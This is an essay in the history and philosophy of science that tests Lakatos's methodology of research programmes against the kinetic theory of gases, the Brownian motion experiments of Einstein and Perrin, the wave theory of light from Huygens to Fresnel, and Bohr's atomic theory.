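Thermodynamics deals with heat, work, temperature and entropy, and requires no assumptions about what matter consists of. Clausius and others built it from the 1850s on two laws, the conservation of energy and the increase of entropy. From the 1870s it made progress on problems that had troubled atomists. Nitrogen peroxide gas has an odd density because it is a mixture of two forms, and the American physicist J. Willard Gibbs used the two laws to predict how their proportions change with temperature. The French chemist Henri Deville,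 who did not believe in atoms, confirmed the predictions with a student. In 1882 Hermann von Helmholtz used energy and entropy together to explain which chemical reactions occur spontaneously, a problem atomists had been unable to solve.

Clark argued that the kinetic theory degenerated in these years while thermodynamics progressed. Chalmers reports several of his reasons. Calculations for real gases were so difficult that physicists had to approximate, and different approximations gave conflicting values for diffusion and heat conduction, with no way to choose between them. Boltzmann derived the proportions of a mixture like Gibbs's from the kinetic theory only in 1896, and he did so by adjusting his assumptions to the known answer, which makes the derivation ad hoc₁. At the time, Planck said that no new results were coming out of the theory and wrote of "insurmountable obstacles". The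 German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald thought that talk of atomic motions did science great harm.

Clark conceded that the laws of thermodynamics give little guidance on what to study next, because they yield predictions only when combined with other facts. To predict that pressure lowers the freezing point of water, for example, one must add that ice is less dense than water. Thermodynamics also did not explain why the viscosity of a gas is independent of its density, so it never superseded the kinetic theory in Lakatos's sense, and Clausius, Maxwell and Gibbs worked on both.

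### Did the kinetic theory degenerate?

Clark also held that the theory's opponents objected largely on scientific grounds, but other historians dispute this. Stephen Brush wrote that their objection was purely philosophical, because they would not accept a theory about invisible things. John Nyhof (1988) also challenged Clark, and stressed that the proposal about smooth atoms had made the problem of specific heats less serious than it looked. Henk de Regt (1996) thinks philosophy influenced the physics itself, including how Maxwell and Boltzmann dealt with specific heats. Boltzmann, for instance, said in 1890 that a theory is an image we construct in our minds. A physicist who holds this view can calculate with smooth spheres while knowing that real molecules are more complicated.

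Ostwald's case suggests that both sides are partly right. According to Achinstein's *Atom's Empirical Eve*, Ostwald objected in 1896 that molecular motions are reversible while natural processes are not, and that mechanical theories had run into trouble in optics. Only his third objection concerned the purpose of science, which he thought should relate measurable quantities to one another without picturing a reality behind them.

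Whatever the opponents' motives, progress did slow. Chalmers accepts that experiments had strongly supported the theory by 1880, but finds little new evidence for it over the next two decades. Argon was one exception. Another was the slight blurring of each colour in the light of hot gases, which occurs because some molecules are moving towards the observer and others away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the amount of blurring gave molecular speeds that agreed with those from diffusion. Chemists were also using atoms to explain mirror-image crystals, the behaviour of solutions and the passage of electricity through liquids. Atomism as a whole was therefore not degenerating in the 1890s, although its most mathematical branch had nearly stopped producing results.

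Lakatos describes the period differently from Clark. He says that the kinetic theory seemed to lag behind thermodynamics "for decades" before overtaking it in 1905, and uses it to argue that a young programme may need a long time to produce its first novel facts. But the kinetic theory had predicted a novel fact by 1860, only about ten years after Clausius began to formulate thermodynamics. If it lagged, it did so from about 1880 to 1905, after its early successes. Lakatos therefore mistakes a later slowdown for a slow start, and the case does not support his argument for sheltering young programmes.

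Physicists in 1900 could not have known that the theory would recover. Chalmers compares molecules with the ether, the medium in which most physicists then believed light waves travelled. The ether also had impressive experimental support, yet physicists abandoned it within a few years.

In the foreword to the second part of his *Lectures on Gas Theory* (1898), Boltzmann wrote that it would be a tragedy for science if the hostility of the moment caused gas theory to be forgotten, as the wave theory of light had once been because of Newton's authority. He described himself as one man struggling weakly against the current of the time. He would explain the most difficult and misunderstood parts of the theory as clearly as he could, so that people would not have to rediscover too much when it revived.

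### Brownian motion

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown noticed that tiny particles in water never stop jiggling. Lakatos says this motion was "in the middle of the battlefield" between the two theories for nearly a century, but scientists recognised its importance for the kinetic theory only late in the nineteenth century. The French physicist Louis Georges Gouy varied the experimental conditions to rule out other causes, and argued that the motion threatened the second law of thermodynamics. A particle that rises in the water gains energy, and if that energy comes from the heat of the water, heat has turned into work in a way the law forbids.

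Gouy convinced some scientists, but most of them already believed in atoms. Sirtes and Oberheim's *Einstein, Entropy and Anomalies* defends Feyerabend's explanation. To prove directly that a Brownian particle breaks the second law of thermodynamics, an experimenter would have to follow its exact path and measure the minute amount of heat that the water loses, and no instrument could do either. Scientists needed the rival kinetic theory to work out what to measure instead.

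Earlier observers had tried to measure the particles' speed. By equipartition a grain a thousandth of a millimetre wide should move at several millimetres a second, yet under the microscope it seemed about a thousand times slower. This looked like another failure of the theory, but the grain changes direction so often that nobody can see its true path. In 1905 Albert Einstein calculated how far the grain gets from its starting point. Along any one direction, the average squared distance after a time *t* is

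*x*² = *RTt* / (3π*ηaN*),

where *R* is the gas constant, *T* the absolute temperature, *η* the viscosity of the liquid and *a* the radius of the grain. *N* is Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity such as 32 grams of oxygen. The typical distance therefore grows with the square root of the time, so it takes four times as long to get twice as far. Einstein calculated that a grain this size in water would travel about 0.8 thousandths of a millimetre in one second and 6 in a minute. The Polish physicist Marian Smoluchowski published a similar theory in 1906.

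Einstein wrote that if this prediction failed, it would be a weighty argument against the kinetic theory. He later recalled that he had worked it out without knowing that people had observed Brownian motion for decades. The old observations therefore count as a novel fact by Zahar's criterion, under which a fact is novel if the theory was not designed to explain it. The square-root rule was also novel, since nobody had predicted it before.

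Jean Perrin, a French physicist, began testing the theory in 1908. He let grains of gamboge, a yellow resin, all of nearly the same size, settle in water and counted them at different heights. Their number fell by about half every 0.03 millimetres, just as the air gets thinner with height. For every 100 grains at the lowest level, there were about 47, 23 and 12 at the next three levels.

Perrin could use this comparison to weigh a molecule. At room temperature an atmosphere of oxygen would thin by half about every 5.4 kilometres, while the grains thinned by half every 0.03 millimetres. By equipartition, heavier particles thin out faster in proportion to their weight, so a grain must be 5.4 kilometres ÷ 0.03 millimetres, or 180 million, times as heavy as an oxygen molecule. Allowing for the buoyancy of the water, each grain weighed about 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ grams, so an oxygen molecule must weigh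 about 4.6 × 10⁻²³ grams, and 32 grams of oxygen contain about 7 × 10²³ molecules.

Perrin's best value from this method was 6.8 × 10²³, about 13 per cent above the modern 6.02 × 10²³. He stressed that the experiment could easily have given a different result. If all the grains had sunk, the calculated *N* would have been infinite, and if they had spread evenly it would have been zero. Einstein had also predicted how far the grains would travel and how fast they would rotate, and measurements of both gave nearly the same number. By 1913 Perrin could list thirteen ways of finding *N*, from phenomena as different as radioactivity and the blue of the sky, and the results lay between about 6 and 7.5 × 10²³.

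Ostwald accepted atoms in 1908. Achinstein says that Perrin's work, together with J. J. Thomson's experiments on the electron, met Ostwald's demand that scientists should be able to measure whatever a theory postulates. Duhem knew of the same experiments but still rejected atoms until he died in 1916, because nobody had observed one. Some of the opposition was therefore philosophical, as Brush and Nyhof thought, but Ostwald's philosophy allowed evidence to persuade him.

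Smoluchowski concluded in 1912 that the second law of thermodynamics, as Clausius had stated it, was wrong. Physicists kept it for large systems, in which random fluctuations rarely matter.

The theory's supporters contributed more to this recovery than Prout's supporters did to the discovery of isotopes. Einstein's prediction came from the core of the programme, and he had studied Boltzmann's *Lectures* closely a few years before. Planck had also used Boltzmann's way of counting arrangements to derive his formula for heat radiation in 1900. In the 1910s Sydney Chapman and David Enskog solved Boltzmann's equations for real gases, which Boltzmann himself had been unable to do. They predicted that a temperature difference would partly separate a mixture of two gases, and Chapman confirmed this in 1917. Work on the theory had occupied a handful of theorists and used almost no equipment, while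 other physicists went on developing thermodynamics.

### What the recovery left unsolved

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the force of Perrin's argument to how little it assumed. His calculation needed only random motion and equipartition, whereas earlier estimates of *N* had relied on guesses about the shape of molecules or the forces between them. Perrin had confirmed equipartition for grains in water, but it failed for the vibrations of a molecule, so the prediction about specific heats, which also rests on equipartition, was still wrong.

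Physicists needed quantum theory to explain this. A vibration can take up energy only in whole steps, and collisions at room temperature rarely supply enough for a large step. For nitrogen the step is about eleven times the typical energy of a collision, so only about one molecule in a hundred thousand is vibrating at any moment. Rotation also has steps, but much smaller ones. In 1912 Arnold Eucken found that very cold hydrogen stops storing energy in rotation, so its ratio of specific heats rises from about 1.4 towards 1.67. Boltzmann and Bosanquet had been right that five ways of storing energy count in common gases, but wrong about the reason. Spin about the line that joins two atoms doesn't count because its step is too large for ordinary collisions to supply, whether or not the atoms are smooth.

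Chalmers denies that any of this vindicated Democritus. The 2009 book that contains his account of the kinetic theory is subtitled *How Science Succeeded and Philosophy Failed to Gain Knowledge of Atoms*. The molecules that Perrin counted were not the unchangeable, structureless particles of the Greeks. Physicists had known since the 1860s that molecules must have moving parts, because they give off light, and Maxwell had carefully separated his theory of gases from any claim about the ultimate constituents of matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that modern physics comes close to Democritus's ideal, since it explains matter by a few kinds of particle with a few properties each. But physicists had to accept those properties one at a time because of experiments, and they include electric charge and spin, which were not on Boyle's list of properties that anyone could understand.

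## The wave theory of light from Huygens to Fresnel

In 1800 most physicists believed that light consisted of particles, and by about 1835 most believed that it consisted of waves. The usual account is that Huygens published a wave theory in 1690, Newton's followers suppressed it for a century, and Thomas Young and Augustin Fresnel then showed that Huygens had been right. Boltzmann also thought that Newton's authority had once made physicists forget the wave theory. This account is right in outline, but it is less clear that the wave theory had been in decline before 1800, or that Young was the one who changed physicists' minds.

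### Two theories around 1700

Huygens thought that a luminous body strikes the particles of the ether, a fine medium filling all space, and that the shock passes from one particle to the next as sound passes through air. He treated every point that a wave has reached as the source of a small new wave, and the surface that touches all these small waves a moment later as the new position of the main wave. Newton preferred the view that luminous bodies emit tiny particles, which travel straight until matter attracts or repels them.

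Newton and Huygens could both derive the law of refraction. If light passes from air into water, meeting the surface at an angle *i* to the perpendicular and continuing at an angle *r*, then sin *i* ÷ sin *r* is always about 4/3. On Newton's account, the water pulls the particle of light inwards and leaves its sideways speed unchanged. If the particle's speed is *v*₁ in air and *v*₂ in water, then *v*₁ sin *i* = *v*₂ sin *r*, so light must travel 4/3 as fast in water as in air. On Huygens's account, the side of the wave that enters the water first slows down and the wave swings round, which makes sin *i* ÷ sin *r* equal to *v*₁ ÷ *v*₂. Light must then travel only 3/4 as fast in water as in air, but nobody could compare the speeds in air and water until 1850.

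| Phenomenon | Huygens's waves | Newton's particles |
|---|---|---|
| Straight rays and sharp shadows | explained roughly | explained |
| Reflection and refraction | explained | explained by forces |
| Colours | not treated | each colour has its own kind of ray |
| Coloured rings in thin films | not treated | rays alternate between two states |
| Bands at the edges of shadows | not treated | forces near the edge |
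| Double images in Iceland spar | calculated correctly | given a wrong rule |

Iceland spar is a clear crystal that splits a ray of light in two, so letters seen through it appear double. One ray obeys the usual law of refraction. Huygens supposed that the other travels at different speeds in different directions, so its waves spread as ellipsoids instead of spheres, and he used this to work out its path.

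The table contradicts a remark in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, where Lakatos wrote that Newton's first model dealt with refraction and Huygens's with interference. Interference is the strengthening or cancelling of waves that meet, and it produces a steady pattern only if the waves follow one another at regular intervals. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Thomas Young* (2008), Huygens thought of light as a random succession of pulses, and Young discovered interference in 1801. Around 1700 it was Newton who used regular intervals in optics. After measuring the coloured rings that appear between a lens and a flat glass, he supposed that rays pass through regular "fits" in which a surface either reflects them or lets them through. Lakatos meant the remark as an example of rival programmes that start in different parts of a field and clash only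 when they expand, but both programmes dealt with refraction from the start and disagreed about it.

Newton had serious objections to the wave theory. He argued that if light were a motion like sound, it should bend round corners as sound does, and that an ether dense enough to carry light would slow the planets until they spiralled into the Sun.

### Between Huygens and Young

The usual story that the wave theory had few supporters in the eighteenth century is correct for Britain. The historian Geoffrey Cantor surveyed 69 eighteenth-century writers on optics in Britain and Ireland and found that only 9 per cent, about six people, took light to be a motion in a medium. Hakfoort (1995), in *Optics in the Age of Euler*, objects that historians have assumed the same of other countries without investigating them.

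In 1746 the Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler published a new theory of light based on a close analogy with sound. Hakfoort found that it provoked far more discussion than any earlier alternative to the particle theory, while Huygens's book had drawn only a limited response. Euler's was the most popular theory in Germany for thirty-five years, until about 1795, so the Complete Dictionary's statement that he attracted no large following is wrong for Germany. Opinion there then turned suddenly. Hakfoort traces that change to new chemical experiments, so Newton's authority cannot have been the main cause.

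The theory's popularity did not make it progressive in Lakatos's sense. Hakfoort calls Euler's treatise the most lucid, comprehensive and systematic theory of its kind in the century, but he is praising how well it organised known facts. The treatise did not answer Newton's objections, and it does not seem to have led anyone to a new fact. The wave theory was therefore degenerating in these years by the letter of Lakatos's definition, although the definition applies to a series of theories, and Huygens and Euler hardly produced one. They published 56 years apart and both claimed that light is a motion in a medium, but Huygens set out to construct the path of a wave by geometry, and Euler to apply what was known about sound.

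Huygens's calculation for Iceland spar could have shown much earlier that his programme was progressing, because it predicted the path of the second ray at every angle. The English chemist William Wollaston tested it carefully in 1802 and confirmed it, more than a century after Huygens had published it. Huygens's programme was therefore dormant for most of the eighteenth century, as the kinetic theory was between Bernoulli and Clausius, and neither had an earlier period of success to decline from.

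### Young's principle

Young, a London physician, came to optics from studying the human voice and organ pipes. In January 1800 he sent the Royal Society a paper defending what he called a theory similar to Huygens's. He raised two difficulties for the particle theory. Light travels at the same speed whatever its source, which is odd if different bodies throw out particles with different force. Every transparent surface also reflects some of the light and lets the rest through, though nothing seems to distinguish the particles that are reflected. Newton had objected that waves would spread around corners, and Young replied that waves in a medium as elastic as the ether would hardly spread sideways.

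The paper drew no published response from other scientists. In May 1801, while thinking about Newton's experiments on rings, Young found the principle that made him famous: when two portions of the same light reach the eye by different routes, the light is brightest where the routes differ by a whole number of wavelengths and darkest midway between. In a thin film, one portion reflects off the top surface and the other off the bottom, so Young could use Newton's own measurements to calculate the wavelengths of the colours. Modern values run from about 0.4 thousandths of a millimetre for violet to 0.7 for red.

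Young then looked for the same lengths in other phenomena.

- In 1802 he explained the coloured fringes around a thin fibre by the meeting of light that had passed on its two sides. The wavelength he calculated differed by a ninth from the one Newton's rings gave, and he declared that nobody need repeat the experiment.
- In 1803 he held a narrow strip of card in a beam of sunlight from a pinhole and saw fringes inside its shadow. When he blocked the light on one side of the card, all the fringes in the shadow disappeared, although light was still reaching it from the other side. The wavelengths he calculated from fringes of this kind agreed with Newton's rings to within about 13 per cent.
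- In his published lectures of 1807 he described sending light through two narrow openings. If the openings are a distance *d* apart and the screen is a distance *D* away, the bright bands lie λ*D*/*d* apart, where λ is the wavelength. With yellow light, openings half a millimetre apart and a screen one metre away, the bands would be about 1.2 millimetres apart. Lakatos dates this experiment to 1802.

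Young also argued from the size of the rings, which shrink when water replaces the air between the glasses. If light slows down in water, its waves are shorter there and the rings should shrink. He argued that on the particle theory, in which light speeds up in water, they should grow.

### Brougham's attack and Worrall's reply to the legend

Henry Brougham, a Scottish lawyer who had published papers extending the particle theory, reviewed Young's work in the *Edinburgh Review*. He called one paper "destitute of every species of merit" and a hypothesis "a work of fancy, useless in science". For over a decade almost nobody mentioned interference in print. Robinson (2023), in *Waves of Enlightenment*, notes that the astronomer William Herschel sent the Royal Society three papers on Newton's rings between 1807 and 1810 without referring to Young's explanation, which the Society had published.

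Worrall (1976), in *Thomas Young and the ‘refutation’ of Newtonian optics*, rejects the usual explanations for the poor reception of Young's wave theory, such as reverence for Newton and Brougham's sarcasm. He devotes the longest part of his essay to the assumption behind them, that Young had shown the wave theory to be better. If Young had not shown this, historians have much less to explain.

The details of Young's work mostly support Worrall. An error of 11 or 13 per cent is large for a claim that two effects have the same cause. To explain the fringes round a fibre, Young supposed that some light bounced off the fibre while the rest bent round it, a mechanism Fresnel later showed was wrong. Young had told Newton's followers that light waves hardly spread, yet light had to bend into the card's shadow for the fringes to form there, and he never calculated how much light would do so. He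 also used the principle to explain the haloes round the Sun and Moon, which ice crystals cause by refraction, but had withdrawn this explanation by 1807.

A supporter of the particle theory could also accept interference as a fact without accepting waves. Young wrote in 1817 that many of the theory's strongest supporters had come to accept calculations based on his law. The card experiment was harder for them to explain, because if forces at each edge made their own fringes, blocking the light at one edge should have left the other edge's fringes in place. But they could still hope to find a more complicated rule for the forces, and Young had no complete theory of shadows to offer instead.

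### Fresnel and the bright spot

Fresnel, a French road engineer, began working on light in 1815 in his home village in Normandy, using instruments made by a local blacksmith. He did not read English and rediscovered interference independently. François Arago, an astronomer at the Paris Academy of Sciences, told him about Young's papers and became his chief ally. Fresnel later told Young that he had reached his first explanations without reading either Young or Huygens, and that he was convinced he would have made his discoveries without Young's work.

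Fresnel's theory of 1818 combined Huygens's small waves with Young's interference. Every point on a wave sends out new waves, and the brightness at any place depends on how they add up there, so Fresnel could calculate it with integral calculus. The theory also answered Newton's objection that light, if it were a wave, would bend round corners. Deep in the shadow of a large object, waves from neighbouring points arrive out of step and cancel, leaving some light only close to the edge. Longer waves bend further round an obstacle. Sound of ordinary pitch has waves about a metre long, some two million times longer than those of light, so sound goes round a doorway and light appears not to.

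Fresnel measured the positions of the dark bands outside a shadow and compared them with his calculations. The average difference was 0.006 millimetres, or 0.9 per cent, and the largest was 7.4 per cent. He also showed that the bands do not depend on the mass or shape of the edge, which is hard to explain if they are caused by forces that the edge exerts on passing particles.

Fresnel submitted this work to the Academy for a prize. One of the judges, the mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson, worked out that if Fresnel was right, the centre of the shadow of a round disc should be bright. Arago did the experiment and saw the bright spot. *Predictive success, partial truth and skeptical realism* (Leconte 2004) reconstructs a simple proof that Fresnel gave in a note.

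Fresnel divided the part of the wave that passes outside the disc into rings, so that light from each ring travels half a wavelength farther to the centre of the shadow than light from the ring inside it. The rings all have the same area and send nearly equal amounts of light, but neighbouring rings are out of step, so each ring cancels half the vibration from each of its two neighbours. The ring at the edge of the disc has no inner neighbour, so half its vibration is left over. The outermost ring contributes almost nothing, because its light arrives at such a steep slant. Without the disc, the rings start from the centre of the wave, and again half of the first ring's vibration is left over. The two remainders are equal, so the centre of the shadow should be as bright as if the disc were not there.

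In the popular version, which Big Think's *A 200 year old lesson* repeats, Poisson thought the predicted spot was absurd and nearly laughed Fresnel out of the room, until Arago did the experiment. Leconte relies on Arago's report to the Academy, which records that one of the judges had deduced the spot from Fresnel's theory and that Arago had confirmed it. Leconte credits Worrall with making the story less romantic and with suggesting that the spot may not have carried much weight as evidence at the time. *State of the field*, a review of the debate over prediction, reports that philosophers still disagree about this.

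The spot clearly counts as a confirmed novel fact by Lakatos's definition, since nothing in the particle theory would have led anyone to look for it. But according to Worrall, most scientists converted to the wave theory in the late 1820s and early 1830s, about a decade later, so this one success cannot have been enough to persuade them.

### Light with sides

The wave theory still could not account for polarisation. Huygens had discovered that when he looked at a small object through two pieces of Iceland spar and slowly turned one of them, he saw alternately two images and four. A ray that has been through one crystal must therefore differ from an ordinary ray, and the difference must have a direction across the ray, since the effect depends on how the second crystal is turned. Huygens admitted that he had no satisfactory explanation. Newton concluded that rays have "sides", which a particle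 might have if it were not round. Huygens, Euler and Young all modelled light on sound, in which the air moves back and forth along the line of travel, so nothing in their waves could distinguish one direction across the ray from another.

The problem became worse in about 1808, when the French physicist Étienne Malus found that reflection off a surface can also polarise light. In 1810 Young wrote that the wave theory as it stood could not explain all the phenomena of light, though he was not convinced that the particle theory could either. In 1815 he told the Scottish physicist David Brewster that he was becoming "less and less fond" of dwelling on his own hypotheses. He did few optical experiments after 1807, but he never gave up his belief in waves, and he followed other people's work on light closely and reviewed some of it.

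In January 1817 Young suggested to Arago that light waves might also vibrate a little from side to side. By 1821 Fresnel had concluded that they vibrate only from side to side. He and Arago had found that two rays polarised at right angles to each other never produce interference fringes, however they meet. If the rays also vibrated along their length, those vibrations would still interfere.

A crystal can then act like a slit with a rope threaded through it. Waves that move the rope along the slit pass through, and waves at right angles to it do not. If the light vibrates at an angle θ to the direction a crystal lets through, a fraction cos θ of the vibration's amplitude gets through. Brightness is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so the crystal transmits cos² θ of the light, which is all of it at 0 degrees, half at 45, a quarter at 60 and none at 90. Malus had already found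 this rule by experiment, and Fresnel's theory explained it.

Fresnel's change led to new predictions, although it might look like a rescue of the theory after the fact. In 1832 William Rowan Hamilton, an Irish mathematician, calculated from Fresnel's equations that a narrow ray entering certain crystals in exactly the right direction should spread into a hollow cone, an effect nobody had seen before. Humphrey Lloyd, a physicist in Dublin, looked for the cone and found it within months.

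Fresnel had to give up the analogy with sound, which had guided both Euler and Young. This was a "creative shift" in the programme's plan, like Kepler's move to ellipses. But only solids were known to carry waves that vibrate from side to side, so an ether that carried light had to be solid, yet the planets moved through it freely. In 1823 Young called this "perfectly appalling in its consequences". Fresnel had no answer, and physicists kept looking for one until they gave up the ether in the early twentieth century.

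### Why physicists changed sides

Lakatos thought that Young's experiment came to be seen as "crucial" only after Fresnel had developed the wave programme and Newton's followers could not match its progress. The dates fit this account better than the legend that the experiment itself decided the matter. Young had published his main experiments by 1807 but convinced hardly anyone. Most physicists accepted the wave theory only after Fresnel's work of 1818 to 1827, and they did so soon after it.

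Chen (1988), in *Reconstruction of the Optical Revolution*, describes two older explanations that both Lakatos and the philosopher Larry Laudan rejected. One attributes the shift to the wave theory to decisive experiments such as Léon Foucault's, which showed in 1850 that light travels more slowly in water than in air, as the theory requires. But by then most physicists had believed in waves for about twenty years. The other, which the historian Eugene Frankel proposed, is that social and political factors were necessary for the wave theory's victory. This view has some merit, since Arago's support and his position in the Academy clearly helped Fresnel to get a hearing, but Arago could not have made the measurements agree with Fresnel's calculations.

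Laudan also argued, as Cantor did, that the two sides had different ideas of scientific method. They held that wave theorists were willing to assume a hypothesis and judge it by what it explained, particularly facts of a kind it was not designed for, while Brougham and other supporters of particles accepted only generalisations from observation. Achinstein, in *Waves and Scientific Method*, replies that the wave theorists also reasoned from observation. They argued that light travels from place to place in a finite time, and everything else known to do so is either a moving body or a wave, so light is very probably one or the other. To explain the bands at the edge of a shadow, the particle theory needs forces that do not vary with the mass or shape of the object exerting them. All known forces do vary in this way, so the particle theory is very improbable. That leaves the wave theory, which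 explains the other phenomena without any such assumption.

Achinstein expresses the central step as a probability argument. Let *P* be the particle theory and *A* the assumption that these strange forces exist. *A* is at least as probable as *P* and *A* both being true, so the probability of *P* cannot exceed the probability of *A* divided by the probability of *A* given *P*. If the probability that the forces exist is 0.01 on the evidence as a whole, and would be 0.9 if light were particles, the probability of the particle theory is at most 0.01 ÷ 0.9, or about 1 per cent.

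The arithmetic is correct, but it would not have persuaded a convinced Newtonian. Someone who gave the particle theory a probability of 0.5, and who agreed that it required the forces, would have to give the forces a probability of at least 0.45. He could not start from 0.01 unless he already doubted the theory. The argument therefore explains why undecided people adopted the wave theory and why Brougham and Brewster did not. Its first step also proved unsafe, because light is neither a stream of Newton's particles nor a wave in a medium.

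Achinstein also cites an 1833 table in which Baden Powell, an English supporter of the wave theory, judged how well each theory explained 23 optical phenomena.

| Powell's verdict | Wave theory | Particle theory |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect explanation | 18 | 5 |
| Imperfect explanation | 3 | 6 |
| No explanation | 2 | 12 |

Powell was hardly neutral, but Achinstein says that by the 1830s it was generally agreed that the wave theory explained considerably more. Laudan measured theories by the problems they solve, so Powell's count is close to the measure he would use. Lakatos would ask which of the 18 successes the theory had predicted before anyone knew of them. The wave theory was ahead on either measure, since by 1833 its predictions of the bright spot and Hamilton's cone of light had been confirmed.

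The wave theory still could not explain dispersion, in which a prism bends different colours by different amounts. The astronomer John Herschel admitted this in 1827 and asked readers to suspend judgement until they had seen how much else the theory explained. Newton's followers could at least explain dispersion by saying that each colour consists of its own kind of particle. If a programme is superseded only when its rival explains all its successes, the particle theory was not quite superseded when most physicists abandoned it. They were still right to abandon it, because only the wave theory was making discoveries.

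### The particle theory and the light quantum

The particle theory had been productive until shortly before its defeat. In 1809 Pierre-Simon Laplace published a particle explanation of double refraction, and Jean-Baptiste Biot built an elaborate theory of polarisation in which the particles oscillate. Robinson says that even Laplace had accepted the wave theory by 1827. In Britain the debate lasted from the 1830s to the 1850s, according to the history *Theories, Experiments, and Human Agents* (1992). Lakatos expected able people to keep defending a defeated programme in this way. After Foucault's measurement, few physicists still defended Newton's account.

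In 1905 Einstein proposed that light carries its energy in separate units, now called photons. Each unit has energy *hν*, where *ν* is the frequency of the light and *h* is the constant Planck introduced in 1900. Light can knock electrons out of a metal, and if each electron absorbs one unit, it should leave with at most *hν* − *W* of energy, where *W* is the energy it needs to escape. For sodium *W* is about 2.3 electronvolts. A unit of violet light carries about 3.1 and a unit of red light about 1.8, so faint violet light should release electrons and the brightest red light should not. The formula also implies that the electrons' maximum energy rises with frequency at the same rate in every metal. Robert Millikan, an American physicist who thought the hypothesis was wrong, had confirmed this prediction by 1916.

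Physicists came to believe in particles of light again about a century after Fresnel, and the change began with a confirmed novel prediction. It looks like a comeback in Lakatos's sense, though he did not claim that it was one. He mentions Einstein's photons only in passing, and he scornfully quotes a textbook's claim that quantum physics has settled the long dispute between the wave and particle theories.

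The claim fails because the hard core had changed. Newton's particles obeyed his laws of motion, and his followers used those laws to explain refraction and the bands at the edges of shadows. The energy of Einstein's light quanta is fixed by their frequency, which is a property of waves, and no force speeds them up as they enter water. Einstein arrived at them from the theory of heat radiation and Boltzmann's statistics, when nobody had worked seriously on Newton's theory for decades. A shared belief that light consists of particles does not put Newton and Einstein in the same programme, just as a shared belief in atoms does not put Democritus and Perrin in one.

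Near the beginning of his 1905 paper, Einstein still wrote that the wave theory had proved itself excellently for purely optical phenomena and that probably no other theory would ever replace it there.

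## Programmes that degenerated and did not recover

Newton's particle theory of light lost to a rival and never recovered. People who argue for patience with declining programmes seldom mention defeats like this one. Three other defeated theories deserve as much attention as the famous recoveries: Niels Bohr's first theory of the atom, the theory of the ether, and the phlogiston theory of burning. All three had real successes, and able people defended them after they declined.

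### Bohr's atom

In 1911 Rutherford proposed that an atom has a tiny, heavy nucleus with electrons around it. By the physics of the day such an atom could not last, because a circling electron gives off light, loses energy and should fall into the nucleus in far less than a millionth of a second. In 1913 Bohr, a Danish physicist, simply assumed that an electron can stay in certain orbits without giving off light, and that the atom emits light only when the electron drops from one of these orbits to another. Numbering the orbits outwards from the nucleus, he found that an electron dropping from orbit *n* to orbit *m* of a hydrogen atom emits light of wavelength λ, where

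1/λ = *R*(1/*m*² − 1/*n*²).

Bohr could calculate the constant *R* from the charge and mass of the electron and Planck's constant. Balmer had already found the lines for *m* = 2, and Friedrich Paschen those for *m* = 3, but Bohr's formula predicted a series for every value of *m*. By Lakatos's dates, Theodore Lyman found the series for *m* = 1 in 1914, and others found the series for *m* = 4 in 1922 and *m* = 5 in 1924. Lakatos says that Bohr had not heard of Balmer's formula when he wrote the first version of his paper, so Balmer's lines are also novel by Zahar's criterion.

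One series seemed to refute him. In 1896 the astronomer Edward Pickering had found lines in the light of a star that fitted the formula for *m* = 2 only if *n* was 2½, 3½ and so on, and Bohr's hydrogen atom has no half-numbered orbits. Alfred Fowler, an English spectroscopist, later produced such lines in a tube containing hydrogen and helium, and took them for hydrogen lines. Bohr replied that they came from helium atoms that had lost one of their two electrons. Such an atom has twice the nuclear charge of hydrogen, which multiplies *R* by four. For drops to its fourth orbit,

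4*R*(1/4² − 1/*n*²) = *R*(1/2² − 1/(*n*/2)²),

so the odd values of *n* give exactly the puzzling halves. Bohr predicted that the lines would appear in a tube of helium and chlorine with no hydrogen in it, and an experiment in 1913 proved him right.

Fowler then objected that the multiplier should be about 4.0016, not 4. Bohr answered that he had treated the nucleus as fixed, whereas the electron and nucleus both circle their common centre of gravity. Newton had made the same correction when he let the Sun move. A hydrogen nucleus is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron and a helium nucleus about 7,300 times, so hydrogen's nucleus moves more. The corrected multiplier is 4 × (1 + 1/1,836) ÷ (1 + 1/7,300), or 4.0016. Fowler conceded and soon joined the programme. In 1915–16 Arnold Sommerfeld added elliptical orbits and Einstein's rule that a fast electron gains mass, which explained why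 hydrogen lines, seen closely, are double.

By the early 1920s physicists were adjusting Bohr's theory to results they already had. A molecule of two atoms can rotate like a dumb-bell, and Bohr's rules gave the *m*th allowed rotation an energy proportional to *m*². A drop from rotation *m* + 1 to rotation *m* should then produce light with a frequency proportional to (*m* + 1)² − *m*², or 2*m* + 1, so the spectral lines should lie at 1, 3, 5 and 7 units. The measurements fitted 2, 4, 6 and 8. Bohr's followers replaced *m*² with *m*(*m* + 1), which changes the difference to 2(*m* + 1) and gives the right lines. The dumb-bell model gave no reason for this change, so it was ad hoc₃.

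The yellow light of sodium was another difficulty, because it consists of two lines very close together and the theory allowed only one. In 1924 Alfred Landé proposed a rule for the splitting, which Lakatos also calls ad hoc. In 1925 George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit suggested that the electron spins. They noted that its surface would have to move much faster than light. For a solid ball of the size physicists then assumed, the speed is about 170 times that of light. Ralph Kronig had had the idea earlier but kept it to himself because he thought it inadmissible. Fowler had remarked in 1913 that Bohr could not explain the spectrum of ordinary helium, which has two electrons, and in 1925 still nobody could.

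The rival came from Louis de Broglie, who proposed in 1924 that a particle of mass *m* moving at speed *v* has a wave of length *h*/*mv*. If an orbit of radius *r* must hold a whole number *n* of these waves, then 2π*r* = *nh*/*mv*, and therefore *mvr* = *nh*/2π, the rule Bohr had used to pick out the allowed orbits. The idea also led to the new prediction that electrons should form interference patterns as light does. In 1927 Clinton Davisson and Lester Germer scattered slow electrons from a nickel crystal and found a pattern that implied a wavelength of 0.165 millionths of a millimetre, where de Broglie's formula gave 0.167. By then Erwin Schrödinger had developed the idea into wave mechanics, which yields the factor *m*(*m* + 1) without adjustment.

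Lakatos lists electron spin among the "sterile inconsistencies" of the programme's last years, but spin was correct, and physicists still use it. He also counts it as part of Bohr's original plan, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as a sign that the plan was exhausted. Two of the patches he cites, spin and *m*(*m* + 1), were right, but only the new theory could explain why.

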